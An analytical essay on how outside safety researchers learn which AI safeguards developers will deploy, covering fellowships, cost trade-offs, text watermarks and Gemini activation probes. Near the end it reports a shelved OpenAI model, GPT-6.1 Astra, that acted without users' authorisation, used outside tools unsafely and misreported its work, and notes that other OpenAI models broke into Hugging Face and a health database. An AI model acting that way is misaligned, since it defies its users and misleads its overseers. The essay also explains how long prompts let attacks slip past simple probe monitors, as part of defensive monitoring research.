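This is knowledge about deployability, and it includes a chore that could have gone unmentioned, retraining after every model update. But the Forum gives no figure for the computing overhead, delay or false positive rate of any method, so it is less exact than Microsoft's slide from 2011. A reader can't tell whether the "minimal latency" that probes add means one millisecond or 50. She can rank the methods by overhead, but she can't tell which have overhead low enough for a developer to accept.

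Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because the practices of the Forum's members vary with their products and the threats they expect. Secrecy is a good reason to omit blocking thresholds, but an attacker would gain little from learning that a monitor's computing budget is under 2%. Individual developers have been more specific in some system cards and in a Google DeepMind paper on activation probes for Gemini, so they are willing to publish more than the Forum's report contains.

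Anyone can estimate some of the missing numbers from released tools. The Frontier Model Forum points to Google's ShieldGemma, a family of harm classifiers with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and to Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion. Computation per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters. If the classifier reads every token that a main model of 100 billion parameters processes, the smallest ShieldGemma adds about 2% to the computation, Llama Guard 4 about 12% and the largest ShieldGemma about 27%.

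With a budget of 5%, borrowed from the BlueHat Prize because no such figure appears in the Forum's report, only the smallest classifier could read everything. It would leave 3% to spare, enough for the largest to read about one conversation in nine. An outsider can thus arrive at a cascade by arithmetic, without having worked at a company that uses one. (Counting operations is only a start, because delay and the price of hardware don't rise in step with them.)

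Code can also pass on a decision without the reason for it. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines several detectors to protect AI agents, and its CodeShield scans model-written code for known insecure patterns. Anyone who installs the software inherits its developers' choices about which checks to include and how to connect them. Similarly, if someone had sent Collins's laser builders a ready-made frame for the capacitor, they would have kept the wire short without hearing about inductance.

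The code contains the version its makers kept and usually has no record of the versions that failed, so a user may not know which of their choices she can safely change. A company may also release one tool and run another in production, so a good result with the public tool might not hold for the production one.

### Readers who lack the background

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal supplied a well-known objection to the idea that publication is enough. In a 1990 article they argued that a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge, which they called absorptive capacity, depends largely on what it already knows. A firm builds much of this capacity by doing its own research, so that research is useful partly because it helps the firm understand other people's work.

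Applied to safety methods, the objection is that the Forum's pages are most informative to people who hardly need them. When an engineer who has served a model to millions of users reads that probes need retraining, she thinks of the data she would have to collect, the release schedule and the colleague who would have to approve the new version. A doctoral student who reads the same sentence may just add a line to her code.

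But a reader may be able to gain the necessary background without working at a frontier developer. Szekeres and colleagues couldn't rely on a published figure for the overhead of a simple shadow stack, so they built one and measured it. Researchers can likewise serve an open model to simulated users, add a probe, and see how speed and false alarms change with the traffic. Cohen and Levinthal's argument is a reason for them to build and run systems as well as read about them. It also implies that the same text will help some outside groups far more than others.

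### Models that have read everything

Language models offer another way to test how much can be learned from reading. They have been trained on far more technical literature than any person could read, but they have no experience of product meetings. If reading were enough to acquire research judgement, they should have a lot of it.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched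 them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

These are poor scores, and generally more capable models have not clearly done better. But the labels measure an idea's promise as research, not its deployability. Baig and colleagues told their raters to score each idea as if they were mentors choosing projects for a four-month fellowship. A top score meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher, the sort that would make a good post on Anthropic's research blog. The rubric didn't cover whether a developer could afford to run the result or how many harmless requests it would block. The raters came from a fellowship programme and an independent research centre, so the benchmark doesn't compare models with the people who decide what goes into a product.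 *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, has the same limitation because it labels its 1,099 machine-learning proposals with conference reviewers' scores for soundness.

TASTE is also only weak evidence that good judgement can't be written down. Before discussion and filtering, the human raters agreed with one another just 53% of the time, so they had no reliable shared sense of quality that a model could lack. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got most of the other 18 wrong. Baig and colleagues found that on those 18, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the written rubric told them not to. That looks more like a failure to follow instructions than a lack of unwritten knowledge.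 Most models also did better with the rubric than without it.

Models are trained only on what people have published. If developers keep their cost limits and false-alarm budgets private, a model's ignorance of them doesn't show that they can't be written down.

AI systems do much better when someone has turned the goal into a measurement. Anthropic built automated researchers that search the literature, propose a fix for one alignment failure, train a small open model for about half an hour, and use its scores on safety benchmarks to guide the next attempt. In work published the same month as TASTE, they reduced ten such failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. They could also learn from each attempt, so this isn't a test of reading alone. But it suggests that a researcher without inside experience can do a lot if she has a clear target and a quick way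 to check her work. A developer could add computing cost, delay and false alarms to such a benchmark, but it would first have to set limits for them and show those limits to outsiders.

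## The view that it passes through people, as in fellowships

Until a developer publishes such limits, an outside researcher can ask someone who knows them. On the middle view, outsiders can learn which methods are deployable, but mainly through mentoring and repeated conversation, because experts often remember what matters only when they are considering a particular project.

Imagine a researcher who has built a monitor and discusses it every week with a mentor at a developer. In the first week she reports that it catches 95% of attacks. He asks how often it flags ordinary coding questions, which she hasn't measured. A week later she has the figure, and he notices that her monitor rereads the whole conversation after every message, which would make long conversations too slow. In the third week she suggests altering the model's internal state instead, and he tells her to drop the idea because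 too many teams would have to agree to it. All of this could be written down, but he might never have thought to include the point about rereading, and she wouldn't have known to ask. Seeing her half-finished design prompted him to mention it, which is how conversation gets round what Collins called mismatched salience.

A mentor can also pass on a preference that he has never put into words. Suppose the researcher doesn't know w, the weight that the company gives to false alarms (f) against added cost (c) when it looks for the lowest c + wf. Her mentor says the company would choose the monitor with c = 1 and f = 10 over the one with c = 5 and f = 1, so w must be below 0.44. Later he says it would choose the 5% monitor over one with c = 2 and f = 16, so w must be above 0.2. After two verdicts she has a usable range, and he hasn't named a figure. Real choices involve more than two quantities,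 so she would need many more verdicts, and one conversation wouldn't be enough. (If the figure is confidential, a careful mentor may give it away all the same.)

### Whom to ask, and when

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that outsiders are much more likely to succeed by talking to a developer's staff throughout a project than by trying to get their attention once the research is finished, though he added that this is "easier said than done". A researcher who hears in the second week that her monitor is too slow can redesign it, but by the time she has submitted the paper she has probably moved on.

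Nanda thinks it is a mistake to write to the most senior person one can find, as people who take this advice tend to do. His own manager, Rohin Shah, has very little time to help, while someone who joined Nanda's team in the past year may well have time, knows enough to give useful context, and can bring a promising idea to Nanda. For the same reason, he suggests writing to a paper's first author instead of the well-known academic listed last. Short, specific questions work best. Nanda is glad to help someone who asks whether a particular extension of a paper is a good idea, provided the idea is good and he has time.

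A recent hire may help more by knowing whom to ask about the serving system than by answering questions herself. The advice also favours people with connections. Nanda says that many safety researchers already know someone at a developer. Fellowships can help those who don't to meet someone there.

Nanda mentors mainly through MATS, a non-profit that runs a large AI safety research fellowship. He takes on about eight fellows every six months or so, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. He often doesn't read their code, but he contributes a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the time. Applying that sense takes him little effort, while the fellows would need a long time to develop it.

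Nanda explains the difference by how quickly people find out they were wrong. A programmer learns within minutes or hours whether her code works, but a researcher may need months to learn whether a project was a good idea. He compares the researcher to a neural network that needs plenty of good data to train its intuitions. A mentor who has seen many projects succeed and fail can share his conclusions with her.

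The wait is probably even longer for deployability. A fellow usually leaves before anyone decides whether to put her method into a product, so she hears her mentor's predictions without finding out whether they were right. If her mentor wrongly believes that the serving system can't tolerate something, she will leave believing it too, like the laser builders who thought their electrodes needed precise machining. A fellow would benefit from consulting more than one mentor, since experienced researchers can disagree as much as the TASTE raters did.

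### Talking like an engineer without being one

Such conversations can produce what Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call interactional expertise, which is fluency in the talk of a field without the ability to do its work. A sociologist who spends long enough among plumbers can ask them good questions, and eventually answer questions much as a plumber would, without being able to install central heating. The plumbers also have contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the job. Collins and Evans think people can't get interactional expertise from books and have to spend time talking with experts, because using a specialist language well depends partly on tacit knowledge.

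The idea helps explain how managers of large scientific projects can make sensible decisions about work they couldn't do themselves. It suits deployability knowledge well, since an outside researcher needs to know how the engineers who maintain Gemini's serving code would react to her proposal, but doesn't need to be able to rewrite that code herself. Staff at Redwood and METR, who talk with developers regularly, may have reached about this level.

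The two attempts to learn laser-building from a man who had never built a laser failed, and fellowship mentors may also be teaching what they know only from others, though predicting what a company will accept is easier than building a laser. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, its account of the interviews, describes safety research and production implementation as distinct roles at frontier developers. A mentor who does research may therefore know the serving team's constraints only from colleagues, in which case his fellow learns them third-hand. Nanda is better placed than many mentors because his group builds tools for Google's customers.

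MATS goes further and says that implementation work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". Implementers have to make one improvement, such as reducing harmful replies, without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. This requires senior engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop. Developers mostly give these jobs to their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. MATS based these claims on impressions from interviews, not measurements, but it runs fellowships, so it has little reason to exaggerate what fellows can't learn.

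However, its claim is about doing the work, and someone can judge a proposal without being able to implement it. MATS also relays a suggestion for narrowing the gap by letting fellows practise on shared computing clusters and large codebases, submitting changes to code that many other people use. They would learn how awkward it is to alter something that other teams rely on, but not which trade-offs a particular company accepts.

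### What a fellow at Anthropic sees

Anthropic runs one of the largest fellowships attached to a single developer. For the pilot, Anthropic planned to support 10 to 15 people for six months from March 2025 and hoped each would write a paper as first or joint first author. Fellowships now last four months. According to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time. Each fellow has about $15,000 a month for computing.

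Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. A fellow therefore starts from a list that somebody at Anthropic has already filtered. This saves her from hopeless projects, but she may never hear why other ideas didn't make the list, and she might have learned more about deployability from those reasons than from the project she chose.

In its job posting for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic says that fellows "will primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs, through which any customer can send requests to a model. They work remotely or in shared spaces in Berkeley and London, which mentors visit. So a typical fellow can absorb a mentor's judgement but sees little of the production system. She doesn't sit beside the engineer who runs the serving code, from whom she might pick up habits that neither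 of them had noticed, as the Glasgow physicists did from their Russian visitor. "Primarily" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic says that one fellow's method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks became a key component of its safeguards.

For a fellow testing how often a classifier flags harmless conversations, getting realistic data is a bigger obstacle than money. A convincing test may need 330,000 harmless conversations. If each is 1,000 tokens long and the classifier costs an assumed $1 per million tokens, the test costs $330, about 2% of her monthly computing budget. But the conversations also have to resemble what Claude's users really write, and a public API doesn't provide those.

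### Other fellowships

OpenAI is more explicit about access. OpenAI (2026) says that its Safety Fellows will work closely with its mentors and receive a stipend, computing support and API credits, but "will not have internal system access". The first cohort started on 14 September 2026 and finishes on 5 February 2027, so it has no outcomes yet. Fellows who want a desk in Berkeley get one at Constellation, the research centre that also hosts Anthropic's fellows there. Fellows of the two programmes could compare their mentors' objections, which is an easy way to learn which constraints are general and which are specific to one company.

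Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes student-researcher and fellowship programmes at Google and Google DeepMind that, by contrast, place people on research teams for several months. Some of the work concerns safety, but the programmes aren't always labelled that way, so it is hard to count the safety researchers who pass through them. Someone on a team ought to have more chances to overhear things than someone who joins a weekly call.

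MATS isn't tied to one developer and drew its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasted 10 weeks and gave fellows $8,000 a month for computing. At Nanda's rate of an hour and a half a week, a pair of fellows would get 15 hours with their mentor in that time. In four years MATS supported 446 fellows, who co-authored more than 150 papers. Its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, says 80% of those who took part before 2025 work on AI safety and 10% have founded safety organisations or teams.

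All these programmes are small because mentors are scarce. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers. A written document could also have reached the roughly 95% of applicants who did not receive an offer.

### What the outcome figures measure

None of these figures measures whether fellows know which methods are deployable. A fellow can publish a good paper about a monitor that is too expensive for anyone to run, and a company may hire her for research skills unrelated to production. The trend is also hard to interpret. Anthropic wrote in its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers, while the later figures were 65% and 35%. But producing a paper isn't the same as publishing one, some people turn offers down, and recent fellows have had less time to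 publish.

In a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. The 123 respondents chose to take part, and MATS warns that they were disproportionately its engaged and successful alumni. Skill was the most common answer, but MATS did not ask whether it included knowing what a developer would deploy. The 24 who named connections may have a more lasting way to learn this, since they can ask their contacts again when the constraints change.

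Some of the fellowships' success comes from whom they select. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd says that fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average than those who don't. Applicants to Nanda's group spend about 10 hours doing a small interpretability project and presenting the results. Kidd also describes a few exceptional people, among them Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for whom the programme's main job was "to get out of their way". MATS lists Apollo among its alumni's achievements. If 70% of an intake would have ended up in AI safety anyway, an 80% success rate means the fellowship changed the path of only one in ten.

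MATS could measure how much its fellows learn by comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place and went on the waiting list. The two groups should start out similar. Before and after the programme, MATS could show both groups the same proposed safety methods and ask which ones a developer would adopt. If the fellows improved much more, the most likely explanation would be that they had learned from their mentors and from one another. Comparing fellows whose mentors work at developers with those whose mentors work elsewhere would help separate those two sources.

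### Where the fellows go afterwards

When a developer hires a fellow, she takes what she has learned back inside the company. If developers usually hire the best fellows, a fellowship is partly a long job interview, and the number of outsiders who understand deployment grows more slowly than the number of fellows. MATS found that fellowships are crucial hiring pipelines because employers can watch a candidate for months. Anthropic lists interest in a full-time job at the company as one sign that an applicant may be a good fit.

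Defenders of the view can reply that most fellows end up somewhere else. Anthropic says it has helped many more to work on safety at other organisations, though it gives no number. Christopher Clay made a broader count for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looking up 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships. He estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits, which would put more than 40% of all alumni at non-profits. About 4.5% worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. Clay calls his results directional. He judged by eye who counted as working in safety, and his sample includes governance and journalism fellowships, whose alumni may never have discussed monitors. Wiblin counted seven people at frontier developers among the roughly 50 Nanda had mentored by the time of his interview.

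Many former fellows do stay outside the AI companies, but no one has shown how much they took with them about which methods are deployable, or how long that knowledge stays accurate. A researcher at a non-profit who stops talking to her old mentor will be working from the constraints of a model that the company has since replaced.

Fellows hired by a lab can still pass on what they learn there to outsiders. Arthur Conmy, one of Nanda's former MATS fellows, now runs the Google DeepMind team that builds interpretability tools for customers' models. He also mentors new MATS fellows, who can ask him what he has learned at DeepMind.

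## The view that willingness to pay matters more than knowledge

The company limits that Conmy or any other mentor describes to a fellow are decisions the company has made and can change. On the fourth view, deployability can therefore change too, so no one inside or outside a developer can learn it once and for all. The same monitor, adding 5% to the cost of serving a model, is deployable at a company that will pay 10% more but not at one that will pay only 2% more. Someone who holds this view may think outsiders do more good by getting companies to pay more than by studying what they pay now.

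Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, offers a framework for this in its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Developers face a trade-off between safety and usefulness, and will give up only so much usefulness. Someone who wants more safety can work on better techniques, which provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or on making developers willing to give up more usefulness, so that they accept techniques that sacrifice more of it. At the extreme, a developer might decide not to train or release a model whose risks it can't reduce.

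### A better method or a bigger budget

Take a developer with three safeguards to choose from, each of which prevents different incidents. The figures are invented.

| Safeguard | Added serving cost | Incidents prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 1% | 30 |
| Large classifier | 4% | 60 |
| Second model that checks every reply | 10% | 100 |

With a budget of 3%, the developer can use only the small classifier, which prevents 30 incidents. If a researcher halves the cost of the large classifier, both classifiers fit and the total rises to 90. Raising the budget to 5% instead has the same effect without a new invention. At 15%, all three fit, including the second model, the kind of safeguard that Nanda rated as expensive.

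Shlegeris describes two situations in which developers would behave roughly like this. In the first, the developer is reasonable but in a hurry. It shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but can't slow down much. For example, a competitor might be a year behind, and the developer thinks it would be disastrous to let it catch up. The developer picks the safeguards that reduce risk most for the time and resources they take, as the advocate would.

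In the second situation, which he calls limited political will, the developer cares much less about the risks, but people who do care, such as valuable employees who could threaten to quit, have some influence over it. If the company will accept changes up to some total cost and lets these people choose them, they will pick the safeguards that give the most protection for that cost. Outsiders can help here without knowing anything about serving code, because good evidence of the danger will raise the budget of a developer that shares the advocate's values but thinks the danger is smaller.

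### When a company has somebody else to satisfy

The model fails when a company acts to satisfy people whose idea of safety differs from the advocate's. Shlegeris's examples are regulators, governments, poorly informed staff and the public. A company that wants to calm its own staff will choose the cheapest measure that does so. If it faces outside risk assessors, it will concentrate on the risks they can explain to their own audience. Campaigners who want a law to require a particular safeguard have to choose it in advance, partly based on whether outsiders can verify it, and company lobbyists may get the law's wording changed.

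In such cases Shlegeris suggests ranking proposals by political feasibility, meaning how much effort it would take to make a company act. That depends partly on the cost to the developer, but also on how easy the demand is to understand, which groups like it, and whether anyone can check compliance. He thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the simple ones. A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would give companies a reason to look for efficient methods again, but he doesn't expect governments to pass one.

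This is partly good news for outside researchers, who can't see Google's serving code but can follow laws and public campaigns. When a company chooses its methods because of outside pressure, they can often predict the choice about as well as an employee can.

### Two text watermarks

The history of text watermarking illustrates both the trade-off and the outside pressure. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words, normally using a random number. With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the previous few words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Readers don't notice the watermark, but somebody with the key can check whether the word choices in a long passage match those the key would have produced.

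Google DeepMind published its watermarking method, SynthID-Text, in 2024. According to *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the method changes only the step at which the model picks words, so the model needs no retraining. DeepMind's researchers also made it work with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up production systems in which a small model drafts several words and the main model checks them together. They then compared users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary replies across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that Google had already built the watermark into Gemini by the time the paper appeared.

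OpenAI also had a watermark but did not release it. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal account in which an insider said releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". Internal documents described it as 99.9% effective, according to Search Engine Journal, but almost 30% of ChatGPT users had told the company they would use the service less if it added one. Digital Trends relayed another finding, that 69% expected such a tool to cause false accusations of cheating. OpenAI also pointed out that anyone could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text.

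The amount of computation required doesn't seem to explain why the two companies decided differently. Google's live test measured whether users liked the text, while OpenAI's survey asked whether they liked the idea of a watermark, and users can easily like the text but dislike the idea. Someone who understood both algorithms perfectly could still have guessed wrong about which company would use one. The comparison is imperfect because the methods differed and OpenAI's technical objection was valid. But the objection also applies to SynthID-Text, since Anthropic, which now uses a version of it, concedes that a complete rewrite removes the mark.

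### What the European law changed

OpenAI has since reversed its decision. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reported that the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine since 2 August 2026, and that existing providers had until 2 December to comply. Anthropic announced in August that it would watermark Claude's text to comply with the Act. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists watermarked models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2.

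OpenAI followed on 5 October with a new method, textGrain. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the watermark as a response to the Act and describes such watermarks as "early technologies with significant limitations". Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking* reports the company's test results. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked passages, it found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% reduced it to 17%.

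OpenAI released a watermark that people can still weaken by rewording the text, the same weakness it had complained about in its earlier watermark. It turned the new one on by default only in the EU, where the law requires it, though API customers elsewhere can switch it on for some models. This is good evidence that the law changed OpenAI's decision and that better technology wasn't the main reason.

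The law probably made watermarking less commercially risky as well as compulsory. OpenAI had delayed its earlier watermark partly because it feared losing users to rivals that didn't mark their text, according to DCNews' *OpenAI anunță că ChatGPT va marca invizibil textele pe care le generează*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have committed to the same EU code of practice as OpenAI, so a European user who dislikes watermarks has fewer alternatives.

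OpenAI may also have overestimated the reaction. Some Claude users cancelled, and Exame's *Claude enfrenta onda de cancelamentos após criar marca invisível* (2026) describes four whom Business Insider had interviewed. They worried that clients or universities would misread a mark on work that Claude had only corrected or translated. But Shah (2026) reported in *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* that Anthropic had seen no statistically significant rise in cancellations. That was within days of the announcement, and people can use a service less without cancelling, so the survey may still prove partly right.

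Shlegeris's model also fails for watermarking under the AI Act, because companies are doing it to satisfy a regulator. Desmarais found no clear legal benchmark for how well a watermark must work. Most people can't check for a watermark either, since OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic offers its own only to eligible groups such as regulators, journalists and fact-checkers. There is a good reason to restrict access, since a university that relied on a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly accuse many honest students. Still, nobody had to show that a watermark few people can check prevents more harm for its cost than another safeguard would.

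An outsider could have predicted the change without a contact at either company. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) discussed the new legal obligations about nine months before they took effect.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," she said (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

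The trade-off was between obedience and persistence. Astra had become better at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission or turned to outside tools when that was unsafe. Jain said the right balance was hard to find, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

In Shlegeris's terms, shelving the model was one of the more expensive items in OpenAI's safety budget. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI hasn't said how much revenue it gave up. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so it may have lost weeks of sales rather than a whole product generation.

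OpenAI's motive is harder to establish. An agent that misreports its own work is both less safe and a worse product, so the decision may have been partly ordinary quality control. OpenAI was also under pressure. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another of its models had accessed an Australian health database. Earlier that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. One decision isn't enough to tell whether the company acted as a reasonable developer would or was trying to satisfy its critics.

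Whatever its motive, a developer that is prepared to hold back a model will accept safeguards it would normally reject. Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a week and cost $20 million a week to run. The company would normally refuse a monitor that doubled the running cost. But if the model were safe enough to release only with the monitor, the company would make $10 million a week by using it and nothing otherwise. A researcher who had learned that this company never pays more than an extra 2% in running costs for a safeguard would already have abandoned the monitor.

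### Thinking like the company

Shlegeris worries that he has made this kind of mistake himself. Early in their work, he and a colleague spent a lot of time imagining themselves as a reasonable developer in a hurry. He thinks this was healthy. Staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions, and the exercise pushed the pair towards proposals with better trade-offs. It also helped them learn how the companies' safety staff think and what practical difficulties they face. Outsiders can apparently learn something about which methods are deployable by practising the company's side of the argument.

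But Shlegeris also fears that the habit biased him toward thinking too much about what people with weak influence can achieve, and too little about how to bring about major changes in how developers handle catastrophically dangerous AI. He has become less keen on having a few people inside companies implement techniques that require few resources, and relatively more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. He still says that anyone developing a technique should consider whether it will be very expensive or inconvenient.

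This is one man's impression of his own thinking, and he doesn't name a proposal he dropped because of it. But if every mentor advised fellows to keep the added cost under 2%, researchers would stop testing methods that cost 10%. If a new law or an alarming test result then made a company willing to pay 10%, nobody would have a tested method to offer. The company might conclude that expensive methods don't work, when researchers had only stopped testing them.

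### Choosing within a budget

The main reply to the willingness view is that a company still has to decide what to spend its budget on. Suppose the developer in the invented example has a budget of 5% and believes the large classifier costs 6% when it actually costs 4%. It will install only the small one and prevent 30 incidents instead of 90, losing two-thirds of the protection it was willing to pay for. With a budget of 15%, it will again leave out the large classifier but lose less than a third of the protection, 60 incidents out of 190. At 17% or more, the mistake does no harm because the company buys everything anyway. Knowledge of costs is therefore most valuable to a company that will pay something but not much, which seems to describe most companies most of the time.

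Even a legal duty leaves such choices open. According to Nature Asia, SynthID-Text has one mode that makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly lowers quality, and another that preserves quality. With textGrain, developers set how much of the natural unpredictability in a model's word choices the watermark may use up. Xiang Li, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who co-wrote its technical report, compares that unpredictability to "a kind of money". A regulator's criteria don't determine how much to use. The European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking techniques on effectiveness, robustness, reliability, accessibility and interoperability, none of which covers the delay a watermark adds or its effect on writing quality.

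Engineering also affected where each company used its watermark. Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, while OpenAI could start with the EU alone. Anyone who had read the AI Act could have predicted that Claude's text would carry a watermark in France, but they would have needed some knowledge of Anthropic's systems to predict the same for Brazil.

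With Astra, OpenAI was willing to give up a great deal but had no technique ready to use. Nothing it had tried kept the model within its instructions well enough while preserving its new persistence, so the company abandoned the release and began looking for the cause.

An outside researcher who doesn't know a company's budget can report how much harm her method prevents when it adds 1%, 5% or 10% to the cost of serving the model, rather than tuning one monitor to a rumoured limit of 2%. Those measurements would still be useful if the company changed its budget, though they might not be if it changed the model.

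## What an outsider can learn from one detailed paper: activation probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has published measurements of this kind for a safeguard it uses in production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team built activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and how the error rate changes with the amount of computation used. The findings informed the probes Google has put into Gemini, and the team offers its experience as a case study for other developers. Nanda is one of the seven authors, and Conmy proposed the project.

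Two months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) said that the company would continue to deploy safeguards against cyberattacks and thought they reduced the risk substantially. Kramár and colleagues give formulas, training settings, error rates and 12 appendices. If a developer's staff can pass on what they know about deployability in writing, a paper this detailed should do it.

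### How a probe works and why it is cheap

To train a probe, researchers run prompts that they have already labelled as harmful or harmless through the model. They record its internal state at every token, in this case at a layer about halfway through. For a prompt of n tokens, call these states h₁ to hₙ. The simplest probe, a linear one, has a single list of learned weights, u, which is as long as the state. It multiplies each number in the state by the matching weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score, u·h. The score for the whole prompt is the average:

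score = (u·h₁ + u·h₂ + … + u·hₙ) / n

The probe adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and flags the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until harmful prompts tend to score high and harmless ones low.

The model already computes its internal states to answer the user, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. In the 100-billion-parameter model imagined earlier, a linear probe adds about 20,000 operations per token, or one for every 10 million that the model already performs. Google's better probes first pass the state through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, which brings the total added to about two million operations, still only one for every 100,000.

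Kramár and colleagues warn that using a second, similarly capable language model as the classifier could double the cost of serving. They put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that.

A probe doesn't need much training data either. The appendices list 3,175 training prompts, including 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. An outside group could collect that many, though Google had cybersecurity experts to write and label the attacks and could take many of the ordinary prompts from real user traffic.

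### Why long prompts defeat the obvious designs

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several codebases. The linear probe did fairly well on short prompts, but it missed 99.13% of attacks in long ones because it divides the sum of the token scores by n, the number of tokens. Suppose that each token of a harmful request scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1. If a prompt has 100 tokens of each kind, its average is 2, and the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, the score of a harmless prompt.

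An attention probe is a more sophisticated design that learns how much weight to give each token, so it can give more to suspicious ones. But in a long input, the harmless tokens can still outweigh them. Even if every harmful token in the example got 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the 100 harmful tokens would have about a tenth of the total weight, and the weighted average would be about −0.4. In Google's tests, the attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks.

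| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
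| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves the dilution problem, because harmless text can't pull down a maximum. But it also gives a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens 900,000 chances to produce a falsely high score. The version in the table caught nearly every long attack but flagged 7.76% of ordinary long prompts, and two other versions flagged 44% and 82% of those prompts.

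Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that takes a weighted average within each window of 10 consecutive tokens, then uses the highest of those averages. In the example, a window inside the harmful request scores 5 however long the prompt is, while a window with one stray token scoring 5 and nine harmless ones has a plain average of only −0.4. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had already published the version with plain averages, along with code and data, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). The Gemini team combined it with the learned weights of an attention probe.

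The other solution is to train the attention probe on long prompts. This worked slightly better overall, with a combined error of 2.38% against 2.64% for the selected probe, but made training 22 times as expensive. With a state of 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, a million-token prompt takes 20 gigabytes, so the training set doesn't fit in the chips' memory. The team had to build special software to move the data in and out.

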